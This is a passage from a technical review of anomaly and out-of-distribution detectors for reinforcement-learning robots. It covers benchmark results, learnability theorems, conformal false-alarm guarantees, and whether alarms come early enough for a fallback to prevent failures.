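These detectors do well on different faults, so a detector's result on one kind of fault does not reliably predict its results on others. OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in the simulated moon lander. Eight numbers describe the lander's position, speed, tilt and whether each leg touches the ground, and it can fire one of three engines or none. A trained policy flew 30 fault-free runs to provide data for fitting the detectors. For each anomaly, it then flew 20 test runs of up to 500 steps, with the fault beginning a third of the way through.

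The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. The last column shows the share of clean steps that would raise a false alarm if engineers set the threshold to catch 95% of abnormal steps. Random guessing would give a rate of about 0.95.

| Injected fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
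| Readings shuffled in time | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Readings dropping to zero | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| Movements scaled up at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 |
| Stuck engine control | kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 |
| Readings up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 |
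| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect unless they were only late. Each late reading is normal on its own, so a detector that examines single states cannot detect it. Prediction error does a little better because it pairs the old reading with the current action, and the two may not match. But if the lander has been firing the same engine all along, the current action still matches the old reading.

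PEDM's low score in the last row is surprising, since PEDM takes the action into account and the altered physics depends on the action. The score may be low partly because the benchmark labels every step after the onset as abnormal, including those where the main engine is off and the physics is unchanged. If that engine fires on 30% of steps, a detector that caught every altered step but could not distinguish the others from normal steps would have an AUROC of only about 0.65.

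Small changes in the dynamics were hard to detect even when they affected every step. When the fault made each movement 15% larger, PEDM's AUROC was 0.61, and catching 95% of abnormal steps would have meant false alarms on 70% of normal ones. The AUROC of 0.927 in the table is for movements 2.2 times their normal size.

PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine anomalies, 0.874. Plain CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than chance, although it should suit gradual drift. Kernel density was best at detecting the stuck engine control, but it reacted to the unusual places where the lander ended up. It did not identify the fault itself, because the log recorded the policy's commands and not what the engines did.

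### Comparing scores at the same moment

One of the eight detectors, borrowed from chaos theory, finds the path in the clean recordings that is most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the current path moves away from it. It at first had an average AUROC of 0.90, which Mittag and colleagues traced to the way researchers usually test such detectors.

The usual test compares a detector's scores after a fault begins with its scores earlier in the same run. But scores may rise during a landing even if nothing is wrong, because the lander first flies freely, then nears the ground and touches down. Suppose a detector typically gives a score of 2 at step 100 and 5 at step 300, with or without a fault. If a fault begins at step 166, the usual test counts the rise from 2 to 5 as a successful detection.

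*Matched-time evaluation* removes this error. For every faulty run, the simulator produces a clean run from the same random seed, and the test compares the two runs' scores at the same step. In the example, the test compares 5 with 5, so the apparent detection disappears. The chaos-theory detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, and PEDM's fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Mittag and colleagues also labelled the last two-thirds of clean runs as abnormal, and the chaos-theory detector still separated these steps from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

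Comparing a faulty run with a fault-free run at the same time step does not ensure that the lander is in the same situation in both. Once a live fault has pushed the lander off course, the two runs may be in quite different places at step 300, so the comparison includes all the consequences of the fault. A deployed agent also has no matching fault-free run to compare against. Its detector has to cope with the upward drift, either by accepting more false alarms late in a run or by correcting for what is normal at each stage.

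### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) followed OOD-RL-Bench with a larger comparison of fifteen detectors in six environments: the moon lander, a two-link pendulum, three simulated walking or running bodies and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. For each environment, they trained ten policies and repeated the whole procedure with each, so the results don't depend on a single policy.

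Their own detector, ACTI, started from an idea in physics. Some processes look wrong when played backwards, and a fault might change how wrong they look. ACTI learns one model that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and another that works out the present state from the next state and the same action. If q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the two models assign to what happened, the raw signal is

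iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

The hope was that transitions which are simply hard to predict would be hard in both directions, so that the difficulty would cancel out. ACTI then compares the signal with its clean average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same step of a run:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t).

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

ACTI had the highest AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. To catch 95% of abnormal steps, it would raise false alarms on 12.8% of clean ones, compared with 22.0% for PEDM. Its lead was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. ACTI also took less than 2 microseconds to score a step, whereas DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending on the environment. The robot arm makes a decision every 40 milliseconds, so DEXTER would be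 too slow for it in some environments. The comparison did not include DEEDEE.

Even so, the backward model turned out to be unnecessary. Mittag and colleagues had planned to test a version with only the forward model, trained and calibrated in the same way. Its AUROC differed from ACTI's by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, and it raised the alarm about two steps earlier. They recommend this simpler version, ACTI-Forward. The test doesn't prove that the two versions are equally good, but it gives no reason to keep the backward model. The backward model may add little because the correction for each step already removes most of the difficulty it was supposed to cancel.

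The improvements came from simpler changes. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps added 0.040 to the AUROC at medium fault strength, and correcting for the normal score at each step added 0.009. Including the action added 0.010. In an earlier pilot with one policy and no matched-time comparison, the action had seemed to add 0.09, about nine times as much.

The researchers also repeated the check with false labels on clean runs. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, gave significantly different scores to the early and late parts, so they would have appeared to find anomalies where there were none. This happened with ACTI despite its correction for each step. The correction also assumes that runs start afresh and follow a similar timetable. That is reasonable for landings, but a warehouse robot on a continuous shift has no equivalent step from an earlier run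 to compare with its current one.

The figure of 0.958 covers only four kinds of fault: noise, readings dropping to zero, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck control. Mittag and colleagues began with the nine kinds from OOD-RL-Bench and required each to have a measurable effect that grew with the fault's strength. They made this selection before running any detector, to avoid choosing faults that favoured their own. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed this requirement, and only four kinds passed in every environment. Delayed readings and action-dependent physics, the two hardest faults in the moon lander, each failed in four of the six environments. A longer delay did not always distort the readings more, perhaps because a running body repeats its movements, so a reading from one stride ago is almost the same as the current one.

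Results were mixed where these two faults did qualify. ACTI's AUROC for delayed readings was about 0.68 in both the moon lander and Breakout. For action-dependent physics, it reached 0.89 in Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on the pendulum.

### What injected faults can show

A simulator can replay the same run with and without a fault, which is impossible with a real machine, and researchers know exactly when the fault began. This let Mittag and colleagues see that averaging helped and the backward model did not. Simulated faults also reveal what a detector misses. If it misses late readings in a simple moon lander, engineers have little reason to expect it to notice them in a car.

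High scores are harder to apply outside the tests. An average over nine faults weights them equally, but nobody knows how often each would occur in use. For a drone on a poor radio link, late readings may be the most common fault, and PEDM's score of 0.697 on that fault is then a better guide than its average of 0.874. The strength of a fault matters as much as its kind, and the researchers choose both.

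The tests also simplify the faults. In the comparison of fifteen detectors, every fault started abruptly at a fixed moment and occurred alone. Three of the four shared faults were edits to recordings of clean runs, so the policy never received the corrupted readings. A real agent with a noisy sensor would respond to the noise, and its responses would affect what happened next. Mittag and colleagues add that their simulations include neither real sensor noise nor hardware wear.

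The code for these tests is public, so future designers can tune their detectors to the same nine faults. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on whole families of faults that the designers have not seen, but someone still has to think of those faults and simulate them.

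## Whether a detector can recognise what nobody has described

The third premise of the substitution argument requires a monitor to react even to events that nobody has simulated. Learning theorists have studied when a detector can do this at all, however much normal data it learns from. The answer depends on what we assume about the unfamiliar events.

### The learning problem

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the problem with two distributions. Normal operation produces observations from D_in, and unfamiliar situations produce them from D_out. A learning algorithm can draw samples from D_in but none from D_out. It then has to produce a detector h that sorts new observations into familiar and unfamiliar. If a share α of the observations in deployment comes from D_out, the detector's *risk* is its overall error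 rate:

R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h).

Here R_in is the false positive rate and R_out is the share of unfamiliar observations that the detector misses. If α is 0.1, a detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 0.1, and one that always raises an alarm has a risk of 0.9.

The algorithm is given a collection of possible worlds, each a pair of distributions (D_in, D_out), but not which pair is real. OOD detection is *learnable* for that collection if some algorithm, given enough samples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable risk in every world. Enlarging the collection weakens the assumptions and makes the task harder.

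### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a scale weighs each box before the robot arm picks it up, and normal boxes are equally likely to have any weight up to 1 kilogram. In world A, the only dangerous boxes weigh 2 kilograms. In world B, the dangerous boxes are a faulty product that weighs exactly 412.37 grams and bursts when squeezed, and no normal box weighs within 0.005 grams of that.

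The gap in world B is 0.01 grams wide, or one part in 100,000 of the normal range. The probability that 1,000 normal boxes from world A all miss it is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The training data therefore almost never show which world the arm is in, and an algorithm will usually produce the same detector in both. If that detector accepts boxes of 412.37 grams, it misses every dangerous box in world B. An alarm at that one weight would cause almost no false alarms in world A, but the faulty product could just as well have weighed 87.21 grams or 903.44. A detector that guarded against every such possibility would raise an alarm for nearly every box. More data doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of boxes there is a gap so narrow that probably none of them would fall in it.

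Familiar and unfamiliar weights never coincide in either world. Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar construction to prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) across all worlds with this separation. When α is 0.1, the limit is 0.09, so the best possible guarantee is at most slightly better than never raising an alarm.

Without separation, the difficulty is more basic. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning requires, for every α,

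min R = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out,

where each minimum is the lowest value that the available detectors can approach. In other words, a single detector must be able to do nearly as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar observations at once. If the arm has no scale, a heavy box at rest gives the same readings as a normal one. Never raising an alarm makes R_in zero and always raising one makes R_out zero, but no detector can do both. If half the boxes are heavy, every detector is wrong half the time before contact. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is therefore not learnable over all possible worlds. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so a better choice of threshold would not help.

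Fang and colleagues also show that, for detectors built from standard neural networks in worlds without overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible observations is finite. Any real robot meets this condition, because digital sensors give finitely many readings. But a reading of 25 numbers, each with only ten possible values, has 10²⁵ possibilities, and in the worst case the detector can't infer anything about one reading from its neighbours. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

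### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learning. In *uniform* learning, the same number of samples is enough for a given accuracy in every world of the collection. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm always stops eventually, but some worlds may require far more samples than others. Engineers can write a sample size into a test plan only if learning is uniform.

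The table gives their results for several assumptions, each added to the assumption that familiar and unfamiliar observations never coincide.

| Added assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning | What it claims about a robot's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | impossible | impossible | Every danger changes the readings, however slightly |
| Unfamiliar observations lie more than τ from familiar ones | possible | possible if familiar observations fit within a known range | Every danger changes the readings by more than a known amount |
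| One of the two distributions has a smooth density | possible | possible if familiar observations fit within a known range | Dangers, or normal situations, become rarer gradually towards the boundary between them |
| Familiar observations have a density and fill a convex region | possible | impossible in two or more dimensions | Anything between two normal situations is also normal |

If every unfamiliar observation is more than τ away from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only observations within τ of a training sample never misses an unfamiliar one. It can still raise false alarms on familiar observations that are more than τ from every training sample, so it needs enough samples to make these rare.

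Garov and Chaudhuri divide the range into M cubes, each small enough that one sample covers the whole cube. If the observations consist of n numbers and no two familiar ones are as much as R apart, then

M < (2√n × R/τ)ⁿ, and N = (M/ε) × ln(M/ε)

samples keep the risk below ε with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For two position readings, with R at 1 metre and τ at 10 centimetres, M is at most 800. About 900,000 samples then give a risk below 1% with 99% probability. With 25 readings and the same R and τ, the bound on M rises to 10⁵⁰. A frozen policy will visit far fewer cubes than that, so it may need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't promise this.

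The engineers also have to know τ, which is a property of situations nobody has seen. Before contact with the heavy box, the distance is zero unless the arm has a scale.

**Smoothness.** Fang and colleagues left open when detection is feasible if unfamiliar cases closely resemble familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness condition is a partial answer. It limits how fast a density f can change:

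|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^γ,

for known constants C and γ. Suppose the unfamiliar observations have such a density. It must be zero at every familiar reading, so it can rise only gradually nearby. For a single reading, with γ at 1 and C at 4, at most 4% of unfamiliar cases can lie within 0.1 of any given familiar reading. The faulty product violates this assumption because all the danger is concentrated at one weight.

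If the familiar observations have the smooth density instead, they must become rarer closer to the dangerous ones, so a detector can reject any region where familiar observations are sparse. The smoothness assumption fails for a robot arm that often sets boxes down right at the edge of a table, because normal positions are common there even though a box placed a millimetre further out would fall.

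The convexity assumption is easy to violate. For example, an arm can safely pass a post on either side, but it hits the post if it takes the path halfway between.

### No free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which shows why uniform learning needs limits on the world. It applies to collections with arbitrarily many situations, each of which could be familiar or unfamiliar regardless of the others.

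Suppose there are 300 situations, and a random 200 of them are normal and equally common. A hundred training samples reveal at most 100 of the normal ones. At least 100 normal situations and all 100 dangerous ones remain unseen, with nothing to tell them apart. An alarm in every unseen situation produces false alarms on at least half of normal operation, while no alarm there misses every danger. The same argument works for any sample size N with 3N situations, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below

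min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

If 10% of observations are dangerous, this is 0.1, the same as for a detector that never raises an alarm. The distance assumption gives uniform learning only within a known range, because an unlimited world can contain infinitely many situations that are all more than τ apart.

These theorems concern the worst world in each collection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because nobody chooses the test data to defeat them. That seems reasonable for worn bearings and dusty lenses, but less so for a cyber-attack, because an attacker can look for gaps in the training data.

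### What a classifier's features leave out

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises detectors that rely on an image classifier trained only on familiar classes. Some measure how far the classifier's *features*, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, are from those of the training images. Others use the classifier's confidence in its answer. Li and colleagues argue that neither method measures whether an image comes from a different distribution, because distance shows only whether the features are unusual, and low confidence shows only that the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose.

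A classifier trained on cats, airplanes and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but using the distance of its features to identify dogs as unfamiliar worked barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The classifier could separate cats from vehicles without learning anything that separates cats from dogs.

A classifier's confidence is not a reliable measure of whether an image is familiar. Confidence may be low for a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, and it may be high for an image of a kind the classifier was not trained on. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

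To test whether a better formula could fix the distance methods, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This gave it information that no real detector would have, but it still could not fully separate the two on difficult image sets. For the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, more than 5% error remained on the hardest set. They call this error irreducible, but it is an estimate, because a more flexible classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses.

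Real detectors did worse than the Oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But combinations selected for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so selecting the right ones would require knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar images the detector would encounter.

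Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to ensembles. As the members train on more familiar data, they become more certain, and they can become more certain about unfamiliar images too. In one of their tests, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Modelling the density p(x) of familiar data doesn't avoid the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an observation x is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), and familiar data determine only the denominator. In an example from the paper, familiar and unfamiliar readings follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data rates readings as more abnormal the further they are from 0, and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates higher readings as more abnormal and reaches 0.92. If the unfamiliar readings were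 centred on −2 instead, the correct model would still score 0.86, but the wrong one would fall to 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on where the unfamiliar readings lie.

### When the dynamics model predicts everything correctly

The criticism applies fairly directly to RL detectors that use an agent's value estimates. Training a network to estimate reward does little to make it represent differences that did not affect reward in training. A dynamics model discards less because it has to predict every number in the next state, so it can register the heavy box during a lift.

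However, a prediction error shows only that a recorded quantity changed unexpectedly. Suppose the arm receives boxes of glass jars with the same size, weight and friction as the training boxes. It sets them down as firmly as before, and the jars inside break. Every position and speed matches the detector's prediction, so its score stays normal.

More processing of the same readings can't reveal the glass. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives a proof for this kind of case. If the readings X contain no information about a property Y, then neither does any feature g(X) calculated from them:

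I(X; Y) = 0 implies H(Y | g(X)) = H(Y),

where I is the information that two quantities share and H is uncertainty. Here Y is what the box contains. Engineers would need another sensor, such as a camera that reads labels, or a microphone.

A change can also alter how often familiar transitions occur without producing new ones. Suppose the grip slips in 1% of lifts during training and damp cardboard raises this to 20%. A good dynamics model already allows for slips, so a single slip may not trigger an alarm. But a detector that counts slips over 100 lifts would easily pick up the change, because it would record about 20 instead of one.

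A detector can miss a change even if it keeps every score it computes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that if a score gives the same value to different observations, different distributions of observations can produce exactly the same scores. For example, a robot arm might normally work equally often to the left and right of its average position. If a fault confines it to the left, its distances from that position can stay the same, so a detector that records only those distances can't register the fault, however long it runs.

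Learned models can also make unfamiliar outcomes look familiar when they predict several steps ahead. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car, but the data did not show the car entering one of the danger zones. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A detector that checked only the predicted state would find nothing unusual. Seo and colleagues instead measure how much an ensemble's predictions differ for each state and action, which can reveal that the model has no basis for its prediction.

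### What conformal prediction guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the threshold for this disagreement with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that can limit false alarms without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose engineers record 99 clean runs and note the highest score in each. They then use the 95th lowest of these scores as the threshold.

If a new clean run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. In general, with n clean runs and a permitted false alarm rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

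k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the runs does not affect their probability. The steps within a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on what came before, but engineers can calibrate on whole runs instead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this to limit the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, as long as conditions have not changed.

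The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. With ten runs and a target of 10%, the formula selects the highest score. If engineers used the second-highest instead, the actual probability would be 2/11, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, leaves out this correction and so treats its error level as approximate.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold with a false alarm rate above 9%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a stated probability.

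None of this guarantees that the detector will catch anything. Suppose a detector assigned each run a random number, regardless of what the robot did. If calibrated in the same way, it would have the same guarantee of 5% false alarms but would flag only 5% of dangerous runs.

### A guarantee for unfamiliar transitions

Prashant and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They write that their detector guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, where a positive is an OOD transition. That would be the guarantee the third premise needs.

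Their detector uses five neural networks, each trained to compress the next state and reconstruct it using the current one. The researchers run the policy in the training environment, collect the reconstruction errors and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the error at position δ. In deployment, the detector raises an alarm if all five errors are at or above the threshold.

Every error in the list comes from the training environment, so calibration gives no information about errors on out-of-distribution transitions. With δ at 0.05, only 5% of clean errors lie below the threshold, so a single network would flag about 95% of clean steps. With five networks, at most 25% of clean steps can have an error below the threshold in any of them, so at least 75% would still trigger an alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed true positive rate also means a high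 false positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce the false positives.

The guarantee can extend to unfamiliar transitions only with an added assumption, such as that their errors tend to be at least as large as those of clean transitions. A single network would then flag at least 95% of them, and the five together at least 75%. But an alarm that went off at random on 95% of steps would satisfy the same guarantee. The detector's overall AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in four simulated tasks shows that it does better than a random alarm on the faults tested. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't test the guarantee.

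Conformal prediction normally puts the threshold near the top of the clean scores, so that the detector accepts at least 1 − δ of clean cases. In this guarantee, a true positive is an in-distribution case that the detector accepts. Seo and colleagues make this explicit by calling theirs an in-distribution recall guarantee.

No guarantee can cover events of an arbitrary kind without accepting just as many false alarms. Some events, like the glass jars, produce exactly the same readings as normal operation, and the detector then raises alarms at its ordinary false positive rate. Therefore

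lowest true positive rate over all possible events ≤ false positive rate.

*GradPCA* (2025) states a similar result as a theorem. For any detector and any distribution of familiar data, there is some unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing.

Data collected after deployment help only in part. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses *adaptive conformal prediction*, which widens or narrows predicted ranges according to recent errors. On ice, the range of predicted positions for a car would widen until it again contained the actual position as often as intended. This is useful for judging whether the car might hit something, but alarms triggered by the car leaving the range would become rare again while the ice was still there.

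A detector that adjusts its threshold also has to tell harmless changes in new readings from faults. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data isn't always enough to do this. It constructs two worlds that produce the same unlabelled observations but need different thresholds. Any method without labels chooses its threshold the same way in both, so it needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

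Engineers can guarantee a minimum probability of detecting a kind of event that they have recorded. For example, they could collect 99 runs with heavy boxes, note the highest score in each and set the threshold at the fifth lowest of these scores. A new run with a heavy box from the same source would then trigger an alarm with a probability of at least 95%. They could measure false alarms separately on clean runs. The guarantee would cover heavy boxes like those recorded, but not ice or glass jars.

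## Whether an alarm comes in time and what happens next

The fourth premise of the substitution argument concerns when alarms come and how many are false, and the fifth concerns whether the fallback is safe. In 2024, Haider and colleagues tested both premises together on the simulated robot arm. They knew of no earlier work on how OOD detection affects the safety of an RL system.

### Five changes to the robot arm's task

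The researchers ran the frozen policy 100 times in each of five altered settings and counted the attempts in which the object fell more than 10 centimetres.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Attempts with a dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box twenty times heavier | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 |
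| Box starting near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box moving at 25 centimetres per second | 44 | 68 |

Haider and colleagues then fitted three detectors to recordings of 100 clean attempts. A nearest-neighbour detector measured the distance from the current state to the closest recorded one. A sequence detector predicted the next few states using a network with a memory of earlier steps. The third was PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models.

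They first scored the detectors in the usual way, labelling every step in an altered setting as abnormal and every step under training conditions as normal. The average AUROC was 0.90 for the nearest-neighbour detector, 0.89 for the sequence detector and 0.90 for PEDM. All three reached 0.99 for the large box, while the heavy box was the hardest on average, with scores from 0.76 to 0.78. By this measure, the three detectors look fairly good and very similar.

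But this scoring gives a detector as much credit for an alarm after the box has fallen as for one before, and it counts an alarm as correct even if the arm goes on to deliver the box safely.

### How much warning the arm needs

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that 99% of the steps in a separate set of clean attempts fell below it. The detector raises an alarm when the distance or prediction error exceeds the threshold. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, apparently by mistake.)

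They call the time between the alarm and the drop the *buffer time*:

t_b = t_c − t_d,

where t_c is the step at which the object falls and t_d the step at which the detector raises the alarm. If the alarm goes off at step 20 and the box falls at step 32, the buffer time is 12 steps, or about half a second. An alarm after the fall gives no buffer at all. With the sphere, the nearest-neighbour and sequence detectors often raised the alarm only after the drop, although their AUROCs were almost the same as PEDM's.

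Whether 12 steps are enough depends on what the fallback can do in that time. The fallback here was to stop moving the arm. For every attempt that had ended in a drop, the researchers restored the exact starting conditions, let the policy run until one step before the drop and then froze the arm. If the box still fell, they started again and froze the arm one step earlier, repeating this until freezing prevented the drop or they ran out of steps. This identified the last step at which an alarm could have helped, if there was one.

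The table shows how many drops freezing could have prevented, how much warning it needed on average, and how PEDM did by this standard. A true positive is a drop for which the alarm came by the last useful moment. A false positive is an attempt without a drop in which the alarm went off.

| Setting | Preventable drops | Average warning needed | PEDM true positive rate | PEDM false positive rate |
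|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 51 of 52 | 0.51 seconds | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 30 of 30 | 0.75 seconds | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Sphere | 32 of 36 | 0.65 seconds | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 11 of 12 | 0.40 seconds | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Moving box | 27 of 68 | 0.81 seconds | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the five settings, the nearest-neighbour detector had a true positive rate of 0.52 and a false positive rate of 0.85. These rates were 0.55 and 0.84 for the sequence detector, and 0.65 and 0.81 for PEDM. The heavy box shows why timing is hard. Freezing could have prevented all 30 of its drops, but this required three-quarters of a second of warning on average, and the arm's readings look normal until the gripper has started to lift. The nearest-neighbour detector gave a timely alarm for only 10% of these drops.

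When the box was moving, freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops. Haider and colleagues do not explain why, but the likely reason is that the box keeps moving after the arm stops. At 25 centimetres per second, it travels half a metre in a two-second attempt, which may carry it over the edge of the table.

This also limits the detectors' scores. The published rates match fractions of all 68 drops, including the 41 that freezing could not prevent. Even a detector that raised an alarm at the first step of every attempt would have had a true positive rate of only 0.40. A better fallback, such as a controller that follows the box and catches it, might have raised the score without changing the detector.

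Within an altered setting, PEDM's alarms did little to separate the attempts that would end in a drop from those that would not. The only clear exception was the setting with the box near the edge. A device that ignored the robot and stopped it at the first step in a random 81% of attempts would have the same false positive rate as PEDM, 0.81, and its alarms would always come early enough for any preventable drop. Its true positive rate would average about 0.68 over the five settings, slightly above PEDM's 0.65. PEDM is still more useful than this device because it can tell the altered settings from the original one, whereas the device would also stop 81% of attempts in the original setting.

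### How false alarms add up

Those false positive rates come from settings in which something really had changed. An agent that spends most of its time in familiar conditions also has ordinary false alarms to contend with, and the threshold determines how many. If 1% of clean steps exceed it and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 50-step attempt is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

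A detector that raises a false alarm on one step in a hundred would thus interrupt about 39% of normal attempts. To interrupt only 1%, engineers would have to limit false alarms to about one step in 5,000.

Successive steps are not independent, however, because a robot's state changes little in 40 milliseconds. If one clean step looks odd, the next probably does too, so false alarms cluster. There is still an average of half a false alarm per attempt, but fewer attempts are affected. If false alarms come in runs of five steps, there is about one run for every ten attempts, so roughly 10% of attempts are interrupted. If all 50 steps of an attempt either raise the alarm or don't, the figure is 1%. Engineers can avoid guessing at the correlation by counting how many clean attempts set off an alarm.

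Clustering can also make an average false-alarm rate misleading. Sinha and colleagues note that a self-driving car will probably meet only one kind of weather on a given trip, even if its training images came from many. A detector might raise no false alarms on dry days and one every few seconds in the rain. Its overall rate could still be 1%, but the car would be unusable in wet weather.

A common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the steps were independent, three successive false alarms would occur once in a million tries. But waiting for the third alarm delays the arm's response by two steps, or 80 milliseconds, and does little against false alarms that come in runs of five. Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem for a drone's vision system, which will sometimes miss an object briefly without harm. Designers need to know how many consecutive misses lead to a crash,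 and how to recognise a lasting fault before that many occur.

False alarms matter more when the danger is rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 would end in a preventable drop, and the detector catches 65% of such drops in time but also interrupts 39% of the other attempts. It then raises about 600 false alarms for every drop prevented. If freezing the arm is harmless, the false alarms only waste time. If this fallback causes an equally bad accident once in every 500 uses, it causes about 1.2 accidents for each drop prevented, and the robot would be safer without the detector.

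### Novelty and loss of competence

With the heavy box, PEDM raised alarms in more than half of the attempts in which nothing fell. The box was unusual, so these alarms were false only if they are meant to predict a drop. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive and not very specific, because it does not show whether an unfamiliar situation is a threat.

Sinha and colleagues separate two things a monitor might check. One is whether the data come from a different distribution than the training data. The other is whether an input falls within the model's domain of competence, meaning that this particular model can be relied on for that input. The two answers can differ, as they did for the network that located runways.

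They argue for judging the whole robot's competence. Suppose a delivery drone's vision system fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and also fails to detect a nearby tree. The same component made both errors, but only missing the tree is likely to cause a collision. A monitor that measures only the vision system's uncertainty would treat the two errors alike. To tell them apart, it also has to consider where the drone is heading and how each error will affect its next decisions. Speed matters too, because a single missed image can make it impossible for a fast-moving drone to avoid an obstacle.

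Alarms for loss of competence would be fewer and more useful if anyone could produce them reliably. But judging competence requires some measure of how well the model is doing. This usually has to come from past failures or from the model's own confidence, and that confidence is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. For example, a competence monitor trained on dropped boxes may be as unreliable with glass jars as the policy it monitors.

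Novelty detection is therefore still useful for checking whether the competence estimate can be trusted. The two signals could also trigger different responses. An unfamiliar reading might make the robot slow down, which has little downside and leaves more time to react, while a predicted failure would trigger the full fallback. Slowing down would not help with the moving box, though.

### Monitors for robots that follow instructions

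Recent research on monitoring has moved towards predicting failure. Much of it concerns *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Many of these models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than by RL, but the problem of raising an alarm in time is the same.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, describe a monitor published in October 2026 that estimates how much of a task is left. While the robot works, the monitor reads the *activations* inside the model, the numbers that it computes on the way to choosing a movement. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the estimate. The weights come from successful demonstrations, where the correct answer is simply the share of time remaining. If successful runs last μ steps on average, the score at step t is

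s_t = (estimated share left) − (1 − t/μ),

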